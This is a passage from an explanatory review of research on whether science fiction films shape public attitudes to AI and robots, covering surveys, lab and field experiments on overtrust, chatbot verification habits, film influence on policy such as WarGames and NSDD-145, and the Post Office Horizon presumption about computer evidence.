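| Nearly every day (3) | Nearly every day (3) | −0.07 |
| Average (1.6) | Average (1.15) | +0.01 |

For someone with average habits, the two patterns almost cancel out. Brewer and colleagues report larger gaps, such as 0.59 points between fans and non-viewers who regularly follow technology news. By these coefficients, a gap that large applies only to people who also rarely talk about technology, and there may not be many people who read about it every day but hardly ever mention it.

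The researchers tested three combinations of habits, which added less than one percentage point to the share of variation they could explain, about 49%. They suggest that the news may reassure fans that Skynet is far-fetched, while people in conversation may dwell on the more menacing films because these are more fun to talk about. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't record which news stories people read or what they said to each other.

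The panel is also a weak test of cultivation, which is supposed to work over many years. The first interview took place 36 years after *The Terminator* came out. If a woman saw the film in 1984 and it had made her oppose AI by 1990, she would have opposed AI in both interviews, and the researchers would have recorded no change.

Earlier, in March, Brewer and colleagues had asked people what first came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. About 11% mentioned a fictional AI, most often from the *Terminator* films, and 13% described AI as a danger. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention fiction, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger or a benefit. As sceptics would expect, people who mentioned a fictional AI were about as supportive of the technology as everyone else, after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

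The specific dangers people named most often were AI taking over or ending the world, surveillance, and lost jobs. They did not commonly name wrong answers from AI.

### Labels, pictures and reminders

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that was also part of the March survey. The experiment used the same 1,936 people, so it isn't independent evidence from a second group of Americans, but it tests something the panel could not.

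Each participant read a definition of AI and then, at random, one of three further texts or none. The first was about how AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, the second was about how it could disrupt lives and even end humanity, and the third combined both messages. Participants also saw, at random, one of three sets of pictures or none. The sets showed the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, two real personal robots, or Skynet's logo with a Terminator and the villainous robot Ultron from the *Avengers* films.

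The pictures alone made no significant difference. The texts had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 out of 4 among people who read the hopeful text and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, but neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no extra text.

Pictures and texts had a small combined effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful text and saw Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the frightening text and saw film villains such as Skynet. The 0.48-point difference cannot be attributed to the pictures alone, because the two groups also read opposite messages.

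Bingaman and colleagues point out that they showed people only brief texts and pictures, and only once. A picture of a Terminator has no plot, so showing it to people can't test the effect of watching the film. Everyone also first read a definition that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves", which may have made even people who saw no film villains think of science fiction. That would have made the pictures' effect harder to detect.

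The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied attitudes to autonomous weapons, a technology much closer to the Terminator. In research published in 2018, which they summarise for Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about these weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public.

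Young and Carpenter varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots", and it made no difference to people's opposition. Carpenter had earlier found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons also did not depend on whether the campaign's name included the phrase. She attributed people's fear to the weapons themselves.

They also showed people a list of popular science fiction films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered these questions before the ones about weapons, to remind them of the films, and half answered them afterwards. The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole.

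However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened the opposition of the most devoted fans. Since Young and Carpenter assigned the reminder at random, it probably affected those fans. It may have brought scenes from the films to mind, or people who had just ticked a long list of killer robot films may have felt they ought to sound worried.

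But the researchers could not randomly assign people to be fans. The films may have turned people against autonomous weapons, or people who already distrusted armies and powerful machines may have enjoyed the films more. The finding also depends on a small number of devoted fans among the 1,000 participants.

When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons instead. Young and Carpenter conclude that the public probably opposes the weapons more because of legitimate worries about them than because of films.

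### Watching a whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two complete films. In *Robot and Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012) is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine, and does not involve robots. Both are science fiction and about equally long, and the students found them equally absorbing.

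Afterwards, the students answered questions about robots that help elderly people. Those who had watched *Robot and Frank* felt they had a clearer idea of what such robots were for. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and 0.97 points when the students answered again about two weeks later.

They were not significantly more willing to use a robot, though. The difference was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 two weeks later. With only 56 participants, the study could easily have produced gaps of that size by chance, or missed a real effect of half a point.

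The researchers' claim that the film increased acceptance depends on an indirect effect. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity was associated with a score 0.38 points higher for how well care robots fitted the student's values and self-image, and each extra point on that measure was associated with 0.79 points more willingness to use a robot. Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.30 points, which was statistically significant.

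Only the first step was randomised, so students who felt they understood robots well may have been more willing to use them because they already liked robots. The last two measures were also very similar, since one included whether using care robots fit the student's principles and the other included whether the student could imagine using one in old age.

The indirect route added 0.30 points but the total difference was only 0.16, so something else must have reduced willingness. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can also put people off it. For example, a student who had never thought about who would look after her in old age might watch *Robot and Frank*, understand what the robot does, and decide she would rather have a human nurse.

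The students rated how well they thought they understood care robots, but nobody tested whether they were right. A film about a robot that makes no mistakes with medication could give viewers a clear but misleading idea of how safe such robots are.

*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, describes an earlier field experiment that used a written story. Before meeting a humanlike robot called Telenoid, 75 people read a short story, a factual leaflet or nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), those who read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than the others did. As in the experiment with *Robot and Frank*, the effect may depend on the story. Appel and colleagues admit that a story about a dangerous invention might have had the opposite effect.

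Igartua and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with 652 people to test how a character's attitude to AI affected identification with that character. People identified more with an enthusiastic character only if they already had positive beliefs about AI, and more with an ambivalent character only if they had negative ones. So even when researchers choose the story, people's existing opinions affect which characters they identify with. This could limit how far any one film changes minds, because the viewers whose opinions it might change are the least likely to identify with its hero.

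No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much people trusted a real system after being shown a film or story about AI. In July 2026, Vicsek and Pinter still described the effects of dystopian stories about AI as under-researched. The closest experiments use other kinds of text. For example, Curro, Cipriani and colleagues designed an experiment with 280 people to test how human-centred and technical framings of an AI system affect trust in it.

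In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 Americans short news items about advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI, such as a program that detects cervical cancer from images, and half read about scientific advances without AI. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest difference in medicine and the largest in dating. But the two groups judged different inventions, and no group went without news, so the experiment can't show whether reading about AI raised or lowered anyone's trust in it.

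### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers counted as science fiction. The Chapman survey included vampires and superheroes, Riek and colleagues used a list of robot films, and Appel and colleagues chose one film about a friendly robot. If *WALL-E* makes people fonder of robots and *The Terminator* makes them more afraid, a question about science fiction in general will combine the two effects, and the result will depend on which films people have seen.

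The technologies also differed. An autonomous weapon is designed to kill people and a care robot to help them, so fans are likely to feel differently about the two. Someone who watched *2001* and *WALL-E* could reasonably conclude that a machine's job matters, and then count as hostile to robots in a survey about weapons but friendly to them in one about housework.

Perhaps the biggest difference between these studies is which opinions they measured. The Chapman survey measured fear, Brewer and colleagues measured support for developing AI, and Appel and colleagues measured willingness to use a robot. A person can support a technology and still fear it. In a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to believe that the generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. If the survey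 had asked only about support or only about these risks, science fiction fans would have seemed either enthusiastic or alarmed.

None of these opinions is a judgement of reliability. A pacifist may oppose an autonomous weapon because she expects it to hit its target every time. A doctor may support public funding for AI research because the systems in his hospital make too many mistakes. A film that made people more hostile to AI might therefore leave their trust in its answers unchanged, or even increase it.

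In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between how trustworthy a system is, how much people trust it, and whether they act on that trust. The studies of science fiction have mostly measured none of these, though researchers can measure the last two. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study of chatbot design rather than fiction, participants said whether they trusted the AI's information to be correct. They also played a game with it for points they could exchange for money.

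Each player started with 100 points and could send some of them to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever the player sent, and the AI then decided how much to give back. A player who sent 60 points, for example, kept 40 while the AI received 180. She finished with 130 points if the AI returned 90, and with 40 if it returned nothing. The researchers told players that the AI was trying to get as many points as possible for itself.

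The question about correct information concerns the AI's performance, while the game mostly concerns its purpose, so the two could separate belief in an infallible computer from fear of a treacherous one. Someone who had just watched *2001* might say that the AI's information was correct but refuse to send it any points. If researchers averaged her answers into one trust score, she would look moderately trusting, and they would miss both the belief and the fear she had taken from the film.

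## Do expectations from fiction survive contact with real machines?

Few studies have asked people both what they know from fiction and what they think of a particular machine, and most of these concern robots. These studies provide some evidence that fiction raises expectations. Whether those expectations last seems to depend on how easily people can see the machine's mistakes.

### A street robot that asked for directions

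The Interactive Urban Robot (IURO) was a research robot meant to find its way through crowded streets by asking pedestrians for directions. *The Good, The Bad, The Weird* (Bruckenberger, Weiss et al., 2013) reports three small studies of how people compared it with robots from films.

In August 2012, five people watched scenes from four films, including *Terminator 2* and *WALL-E*, and then a video of the robot IURO asking for directions. They rated IURO rather poorly because it talked and interacted less well than the film robots. They called robots "iron idiots", yet expected them to match or exceed human abilities. The comparison was harsh, since almost any real robot would look clumsy straight after *Terminator 2*.

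In October the researchers interviewed 15 passers-by who had interacted with the robot IURO during a field trial or watched someone else do so. Nearly all said they disliked science fiction films, but nearly all mentioned R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*. Nobody felt unsafe near IURO. They thought it was too large and should have hands. They also weren't sure that anyone would soon build robots as perfect as those in films.

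Bruckenberger and colleagues conclude that people's expectations are not yet fixed, and that meeting a real robot makes them more realistic. That is plausible, but they interviewed the passers-by only after the encounter, so they could not distinguish people whose expectations had changed from people who had never believed the films.

The third study was an online survey of 58 people, mainly students, who watched a video of IURO in the street. About 60% said that fictional robots had most influenced their opinion of robots, compared with 24% for media reports about real robots and 16% for their own experience. Although 41% thought that robots might one day turn against humanity, 81% said they would have no safety concerns about meeting IURO in public, so many respondents must have held both views.

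The nine people who gave most weight to their own experience all felt neutral about fictional robots. However, when the survey asked which qualities a robot should have, their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who relied on fiction. With only nine people in the group, the survey could have missed a real difference. The question was also about what people wanted from robots, which may not be what they expected.

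### What people expect of robots

In *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) tried to separate people's wishes for robots from their expectations. About half of the 13 students they interviewed wanted robots to be able to show empathy, but most expected them to have none.

The researchers then surveyed 433 people online, most of them young and well educated. Only 46 had encountered a social robot, one built to talk and interact with people, although 265 had come into contact with a robotic vacuum cleaner or lawnmower. On average, they remembered nine of the 25 film and television robots on a list. Asked what robots can do, they rated machine-like skills at an average of 3.56 out of 5 and human-like skills at only 1.56. Fiction is full of robots with feelings, so these people clearly did not expect real robots to share everything they had seen on screen.

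Horstmann and Krämer combined people's contact with real robots, exposure to reports about them, and knowledge of fictional robots into one score. People with higher scores thought robots were more skilled, and people who thought robots were more skilled were more likely to expect them in their daily lives. Knowledge of fictional robots had the largest weight in the score, at 0.66, compared with 0.52 for reports and 0.25 for contact.

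These weights show how closely each kind of experience is related to the combined score, not how much each one raises expectations. A woman who has watched many documentaries about robotics and many robot films will score highly, but the model can't show whether the documentaries or the films impressed her.

The researchers analysed fear separately. People who knew more film villains, such as HAL and the Terminator, were more likely to expect robots to rebel. The relationship was modest, at 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and everything the researchers measured explained less than 6% of the differences between people. Knowing more villains had no significant relationship with general anxiety about humanoid robots, which depended much more on whether people liked technology. People with more experience of real robots expected rebellion slightly less, but this could have been chance.

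The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Participants went through the list of film robots before they said what they expected of real ones, so the villains were fresh in their minds.

An earlier study, described in *Attitudes toward robots* (Naneva, 2021), found expectations closer to the idea of the infallible computer. In 2010, Kriz and colleagues examined 12 science fiction films and found that most of the main robot characters were at least as good as people at tasks such as solving problems, while many lacked human social behaviour. The researchers then showed 77 engineering students a real robot called PeopleBot, and the students expected the same combination of good reasoning and weaker social skills. But they could have formed that view by using ordinary computers, which were excellent at arithmetic but lacked social skills.

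### From film characters to a robot called Ray

A fictional robot might also affect how people feel about real ones without changing what they believe about them. In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) tested both possibilities with 410 American adults. Participants first explained in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named robot characters from memory and rated how good each one was and how much sympathy they felt for it. Finally, they watched a video of Ray, a real humanoid robot that talks about what it can do, and said how much they trusted it and whether they would work with it on a project.

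Most people described robots as programmed machines that perform tasks and differ from humans. Their descriptions were not significantly related to how many fictional robots they could name or how they felt about those characters.

People who found the fictional robots they remembered good and sympathetic were more likely to trust Ray, to think it could have feelings, and to accept an invitation to work with it. The relationship was weak, with the two sets of ratings sharing about 7% of their variation. It may also reflect that some people rate everything generously.

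Banks measured trust in Ray's reliability separately from trust in its sincerity, and people who felt more sympathy for film robots tended to trust Ray more in both respects. This fits Lee and See's point that people infer one basis for trust from another. A lovable film robot could therefore make someone overtrust a real robot's competence, even if the film contained no information about how often real robots make mistakes.

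Banks also found that the number of characters people remembered didn't matter, but this finding is less secure. The published statistics imply that it comes from tests on only 49 participants, compared with about 400 for the test of sympathy. Remembering characters is also a poor measure of how much science fiction someone has watched, because a person can watch hundreds of hours and forget the names.

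Naneva's review of 97 studies found that people were positive about social robots overall, but that the robots' design, their jobs and people's contact with them could not fully explain why opinions varied. Naneva suggests an explanation based on a theory by the psychologists Lord and Lepper, who proposed that people judge a category by whichever example comes to mind. Someone who thinks of the Terminator one day and their robot vacuum cleaner the next may therefore give two different opinions of robots without having changed their mind about either machine.

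Naneva then ran two experiments. In the first, people saw the same robots, but some thought they were real and others thought they were fictional. Those who thought the robots were real reported more positive attitudes toward them and toward robots in general. In the second, Naneva showed people pictures of either real or fictional robots. Those who saw the real ones had more positive implicit attitudes, meaning automatic associations rather than stated opinions.

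Different attitudes changed in the two experiments. The first affected stated opinions but not implicit attitudes, and the second did the opposite. In both, however, the difference favoured real robots, which suggests that thinking of robots as fictional makes people like them a little less. Years of films about killer robots could explain this, or people may be more impressed by a machine that somebody has built.

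### Following a robot that got lost

People don't always act on their stated attitudes, especially when they have little time to think. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire alarm in 2016 to see whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes what happened:

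1. Each of 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher was controlling it.
2. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice. With several, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.
3. The volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article in the conference room. Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm.
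4. When they opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by was marked with exit signs.

The researchers expected people to ignore a robot that had just got lost, but Robinette reported that every participant followed it, no matter how badly it had performed earlier. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. According to R&D World, 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it for further instructions and only three left by the marked exit.

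Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said people seem to believe that robots "would never make mistakes or have any kind of fault". That matches the infallible computer of fiction, but the experiment did not measure exposure to fiction, so it can't show where such a belief came from.

The study can't show that the volunteers held this belief. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure to people under time pressure. The volunteers might equally have followed a human fire warden who had taken a wrong turn earlier. Some could have reasoned that a robot built for emergencies might be able to find the fire exits even if it was bad at finding conference rooms.

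People were less forgiving of a robot's mistakes when there was no smoke. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report that in their earlier experiments a single mistake could greatly reduce people's trust in a robot. They then tested ways to restore that trust in a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. An apology or a promise to do better could restore it, but only if it came when the robot asked people to trust it again.

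The simulations fit the perfect automation schema, in which people are unforgiving when a machine fails. In the staged fire, contrary to the schema, volunteers relied on the robot even after seeing it fail. Questionnaires and simulations may therefore be a poor guide to what people do when an alarm is ringing.

*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a later experiment with a similar result. Researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning their 112 participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. About 95% followed it.

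### How often people check a chatbot

In 2012 IURO was a novelty, but many people now use a chatbot every day. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent users, most of them young and most of them studying or working in computing or engineering. About 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's answers before acting on them, and only 37% agreed that they generally trust those answers.

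When asked what they always check, 68% of respondents chose factual content and 52% chose numbers. Mathematical errors were also among their most frequently mentioned reasons for doubt. They can't have learned to expect such errors from HAL, and it's more likely that they, or people they knew, had caught chatbots getting sums wrong.

The wider population seems to check less consistently. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 American AI users and found that most check answers at least some of the time, usually by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 11% of participants said they never check. Both findings rely on self-reports, which probably overstate how often people check, since few like to admit being careless.

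It isn't clear that trusting a chatbot makes people check less. Pyae found almost no correlation between trust and checking (0.01), though a survey of this size could have missed a weak one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which recorded how people searched for information with a chatbot, found that those who already trusted chatbots were less likely to consult outside sources. Some participants tended to check and others tended not to, whatever the question. People who knew more about chatbots did not check more often, but they got more answers right when the chatbot was wrong.

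Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 934 people for *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* and found that those who used AI more often, and for more purposes, trusted it more. The survey can't show whether the use or the trust came first. Even if use does build trust, that trust may not match how reliable the AI is.

Frequent chatbot users have much more experience with the technology than the people who met IURO had with robots. By Lee and See's reasoning, that experience should now matter more than films when they judge a chatbot, and their doubts about its arithmetic suggest that it does. But none of these chatbot studies was designed to measure what people had watched, so nobody has compared the two influences directly. Fiction may still matter more for humanoid robots, which few people have used.

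### Mistakes that sound right

Experience can correct an expectation only if people notice when the machine is wrong. Anyone watching IURO could tell that it spoke less well than C-3PO. A chatbot's errors can be harder to notice because, as Warren and colleagues point out, fluent text can be false and still sound plausible.

Many people check a chatbot's answers only when something seems odd. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Suppose someone with this habit asks a chatbot 100 questions and it gets 10 wrong. Four of the wrong answers look strange, so she checks them and finds the errors. She accepts the other six, so as far as she knows, the chatbot is right 96% of the time, although the true figure is 90%.

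Now suppose a new version gets only eight answers wrong, but they are so well worded that only one looks strange. She will think the chatbot is right 99% of the time, and she will accept seven wrong answers instead of six. The chatbot has become more reliable, but she overestimates its reliability by more than before. She could make this mistake without ever having seen a film about a computer.

In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with sources or an indication of how confident the chatbot was, and others came with neither. These additions slightly changed how people judged the answers at first, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether an answer was correct, which they usually aren't told in everyday use.

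Statements of confidence can also mislead. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean how much of the answer was right or how closely it matched its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Another, who sounds much like an all-or-none thinker, was asked to imagine a confident answer that turned out to be wrong. He replied, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

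Film computers may have helped make fluent speech seem like a sign of reliability. HAL speaks calmly, in complete sentences, and never says he is guessing. But people also judge one another this way, and may trust a doctor who answers promptly more than one who hesitates. None of these experiments varied how fluently a machine spoke while also measuring what people had watched, so they can't show whether any trust in fluent machines comes from films or from everyday conversation.

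## Did fiction influence engineers and governments?

Fiction's effect on public attitudes is hard to isolate because millions of people watch the same films and read the same news. Its effect on a presidential directive or a computer interface is easier to trace because each has authors and a date. Historians can sometimes find out whether those people had seen a particular film and whether their work was already under way. In most of the well-documented cases, a film drew attention to something that specialists were already building or worried about.

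### Fictional robots in computing papers

In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019), Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues searched the full texts of publications in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, for 18 well-known screen robots. They took the robots from Carnegie Mellon University's Robot Hall of Fame and a list compiled by users of the film site IMDb. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications between 1973 and 2017, or little more than two publications a year.

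Philosophical papers mentioned the film robots more often than technical or theoretical papers did. Computing researchers therefore seem to have brought them up mainly when discussing what machines might be like, and less often when explaining how they had built one. Most mentions were neutral or hopeful, and the robots' voices and dialogue were becoming a popular subject.

A count like this can miss much of fiction's influence. An engineer who went into robotics because of R2-D2 has no reason to say so in a paper about motor control. The count can also exaggerate influence, since a researcher may add a mention of a film robot to the introduction after finishing the work.

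Engineers do credit fiction in other settings. DeFalco writes in *Reading Robots* that they often name *Star Wars*, Asimov's novels and Pixar films as inspiration for how their robots look and behave. Pintér points out that Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are known science fiction fans, and thinks this affects their investments in space travel and, in Musk's case, AI. But nobody knows what these people would have built if they had read something else. A robot's appearance and mannerisms also have little to do with its reliability.

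### Films as prototypes

A film can also help engineers by winning support for a technology they want to build. Kirby (2010), in *The Future Is Now*, calls such a fictional technology a "diegetic prototype", from "diegesis", film scholars' term for the world inside a story. The audience sees people using it as part of ordinary life, and it works whenever the script requires it to, while a real prototype costs money and may break down in front of investors.

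Kirby's first example is *Threshold* (1981), in which a surgeon gives a young woman a permanent artificial heart. Eleven doctors advised the film-makers, including Robert Jarvik, who modelled the film's heart on his own invention, the Jarvik-7. In the story, a patient's body rejects a donor heart, which shows why an artificial one is needed. The doctors assure the woman she will be the same person afterwards. When the surgeon switches the heart on, it whirrs faintly and blood flows through it. She leaves hospital without complications.

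Surgeons in Utah implanted a Jarvik-7 in a real patient, Barney Clark, in December 1982. Clark lived for 112 days, attached by hoses to a large air compressor. One of the heart's valves broke within two weeks, and surgeons had to operate again. The film had shown the public a much more reliable device than the one Clark received.

The operation would probably have happened without the film *Threshold*. By Kirby's account, the artificial heart already existed and researchers had tested it in animals, so the remaining task was to persuade the public to accept its use in people. The film may have helped persuade them, but its release a year before the operation is not evidence that it did.

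Kirby makes a stronger claim about two films, *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), which is about virtual reality, and *Minority Report* (2002), in which Tom Cruise sorts through video by waving his gloved hands. He writes that they led directly to funding and real prototypes. John Underkoffler, the adviser behind the gesture system in *Minority Report*, had worked on related interfaces at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later co-founded a company to sell one. The film may have affected which technology investors noticed, but Underkoffler had the idea before he joined the production.

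This kind of influence is relevant to overtrust. Kirby notes that popular films need their technology to work for the story to move forward, unless the plot is about its failure. People promoting a technology also try to leave out scenes that make it look risky. Someone who invested in gesture control after watching *Minority Report* had seen it work perfectly for an actor, but the film didn't show how often a real system would misread hand movements.

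Film-makers don't always do what promoters want. *The Lawnmower Man* annoyed many people working on virtual reality by turning into a horror story in which a man uses the technology to try to take over the world's computers.

### Marvin Minsky and HAL

For *2001*, the best-documented influence is an engineer's influence on the film. Kubrick consulted Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence group in 1959. In an interview for *HAL's Legacy*, a 1997 book about the film's science, Minsky recalled seeing an early set for HAL covered in colourful labels. He told Kubrick that a real computer of that kind would probably consist of plain black boxes, because it could identify what was in each one without labels. Kubrick had the set redesigned.

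Minsky also discussed what computers might do by 2001, though by his account Kubrick told him little about the plot. HAL's ability to hold a conversation was therefore close to what a leading researcher expected. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In Clarke's novel, Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good make a breakthrough in the 1980s that makes HAL possible.

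HAL's supposedly perfect record and the murders came from the writers, not from Minsky's advice. His research didn't depend on the film, since he had already been working on machine intelligence for years. But his advice probably made HAL look and sound more convincing, and viewers who found HAL plausible were partly responding to an expert's forecast.

### WarGames and the White House

The strongest evidence that a film affected government policy on computers concerns *WarGames*. In the film, a teenager has his computer dial one telephone number after another in search of a games company, and he accidentally breaks into a military computer. He asks it to play a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and the computer nearly starts an actual nuclear war.

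President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war:

1. The next Wednesday, Reagan met senior officials and members of Congress to discuss nuclear missiles and arms talks. He put down his notes and told them the plot of the film.
2. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey said he would look into it.
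3. A week later, Vessey came back and told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".
4. Officials spent months on memos and studies. On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

The directive warned that such systems were "highly susceptible to interception" and unauthorised access. It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting these systems. Some members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency power over civilian computers, and a 1987 law moved most of the responsibility for unclassified systems to a civilian standards agency.

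Lou Cannon's 1991 biography of Reagan also describes the president retelling the plot to members of Congress, so Kaplan isn't the only source for that part of the story. The evidence for the question to Vessey and the reply is weaker, because it comes mainly from interviews Kaplan conducted decades later.

Congress also used *WarGames*. In September 1983, a House subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman opened hearings on computer security by showing a clip from the film. One witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of a Milwaukee group that had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The following year, a House committee report on a computer crime bill called the film a "realistic representation" of how a personal computer could dial and enter other systems. Congress passed the first federal law against computer crime in October 1984.

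Work on both policies had begun before the film. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a computer crime bill in 1977, and the Defense Department had opened a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. The Milwaukee break-ins would have alarmed Congress even without the film. *WarGames* also drew on an expert's warning. Its writers had asked the computer scientist Willis Ware whether the break-in was plausible, and Ware, who had been writing about this danger since 1967, said it was, because officers who wanted to work from home might leave a connection open.

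A directive on computer security was therefore likely eventually. The film probably led the president to ask about the subject in June 1983, when his generals had not put it at the top of his agenda, and it gave legislators a scene that every voter could understand. It would thus have affected timing and attention, but the surviving accounts can't show how many months sooner the directive or the legislation came as a result.

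Reagan also did not ask about the other fault in the film, which was that the computer confused a game with an attack. A similar error had already happened on 9 November 1979, when screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. But the directive was about keeping out intruders and eavesdroppers, and did not cover whether a warning computer gives the right answer when nobody has tampered with it.

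### Mission: Impossible and an executive order

Before President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, the Associated Press reported that day. In the film, a rogue AI tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

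Reed also described Biden seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and learning that software could copy a person's voice from three seconds of speech. He did not claim that the film caused the order. The story comes from one aide, who was speaking to a reporter on the day the administration wanted publicity for the order.

The film is unlikely to have prompted the White House's work on AI, which was under way before the film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. The White House had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022 and called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023. On 21 July, it announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said it was developing an executive order.

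Most of the order's contents also have no counterpart in the film. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, which would be a reasonable response to a rogue AI. But it also dealt with discrimination in housing and benefits, fraud, labels for AI-generated content, privacy and jobs. The order would probably have been much the same if Biden had not seen the film. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

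### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

In the British Post Office scandal, overtrust in computers sent innocent people to prison. That overtrust came from the law and from institutions. The television drama about the scandal, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* (2024), portrays real events. The scandal is the clearest evidence here that a society can treat a computer as almost infallible without any traceable influence from science fiction.

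From 1999, the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to repay any losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the missing money and prosecuted the subpostmaster. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the faulty system.

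Prosecutors once faced a stricter rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement from a computer was inadmissible in a criminal trial unless the side relying on it could show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. The Post Office complained that prosecutions could fail on such technical requirements. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

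A presumption from common law, the body of rules made by judges, remained. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Judges had developed it for much simpler devices. In 1950 an English court accepted a police car's speedometer reading without separate proof that it was accurate, and in 1964 another court presumed that traffic lights were working properly.

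Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should hold £30,000, but the subpostmaster can find only £26,000. Under section 69, the prosecutor would first have had to show that Horizon was working properly. Under the presumption, the court assumes that the £30,000 is right and £4,000 is missing. The prosecutor still has to prove that the subpostmaster was dishonest, but the subpostmaster must produce some evidence that the figure is wrong before the prosecutor has to show that Horizon was working properly.

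A subpostmaster can rarely rebut the legal presumption that a computer was working correctly. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that the evidence needed to do so is unlikely to be available without access to the system. The records of Horizon's errors belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu, and the subpostmaster's printouts came from the machine she was trying to challenge.

Even if Horizon had been right nearly all the time, that would not have justified presuming that each of its figures was correct. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software gets one balance in 1,000 wrong. It will produce 120 wrong balances a year, of which perhaps 60 show a false shortfall. If 40 subpostmasters steal in the same year, and each theft produces one shortfall, software errors will account for 60 of the 100 shortfalls. A court that presumes each figure is right because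 the system is 99.9% accurate will be wrong about most of the shortfalls that investigators bring to it.

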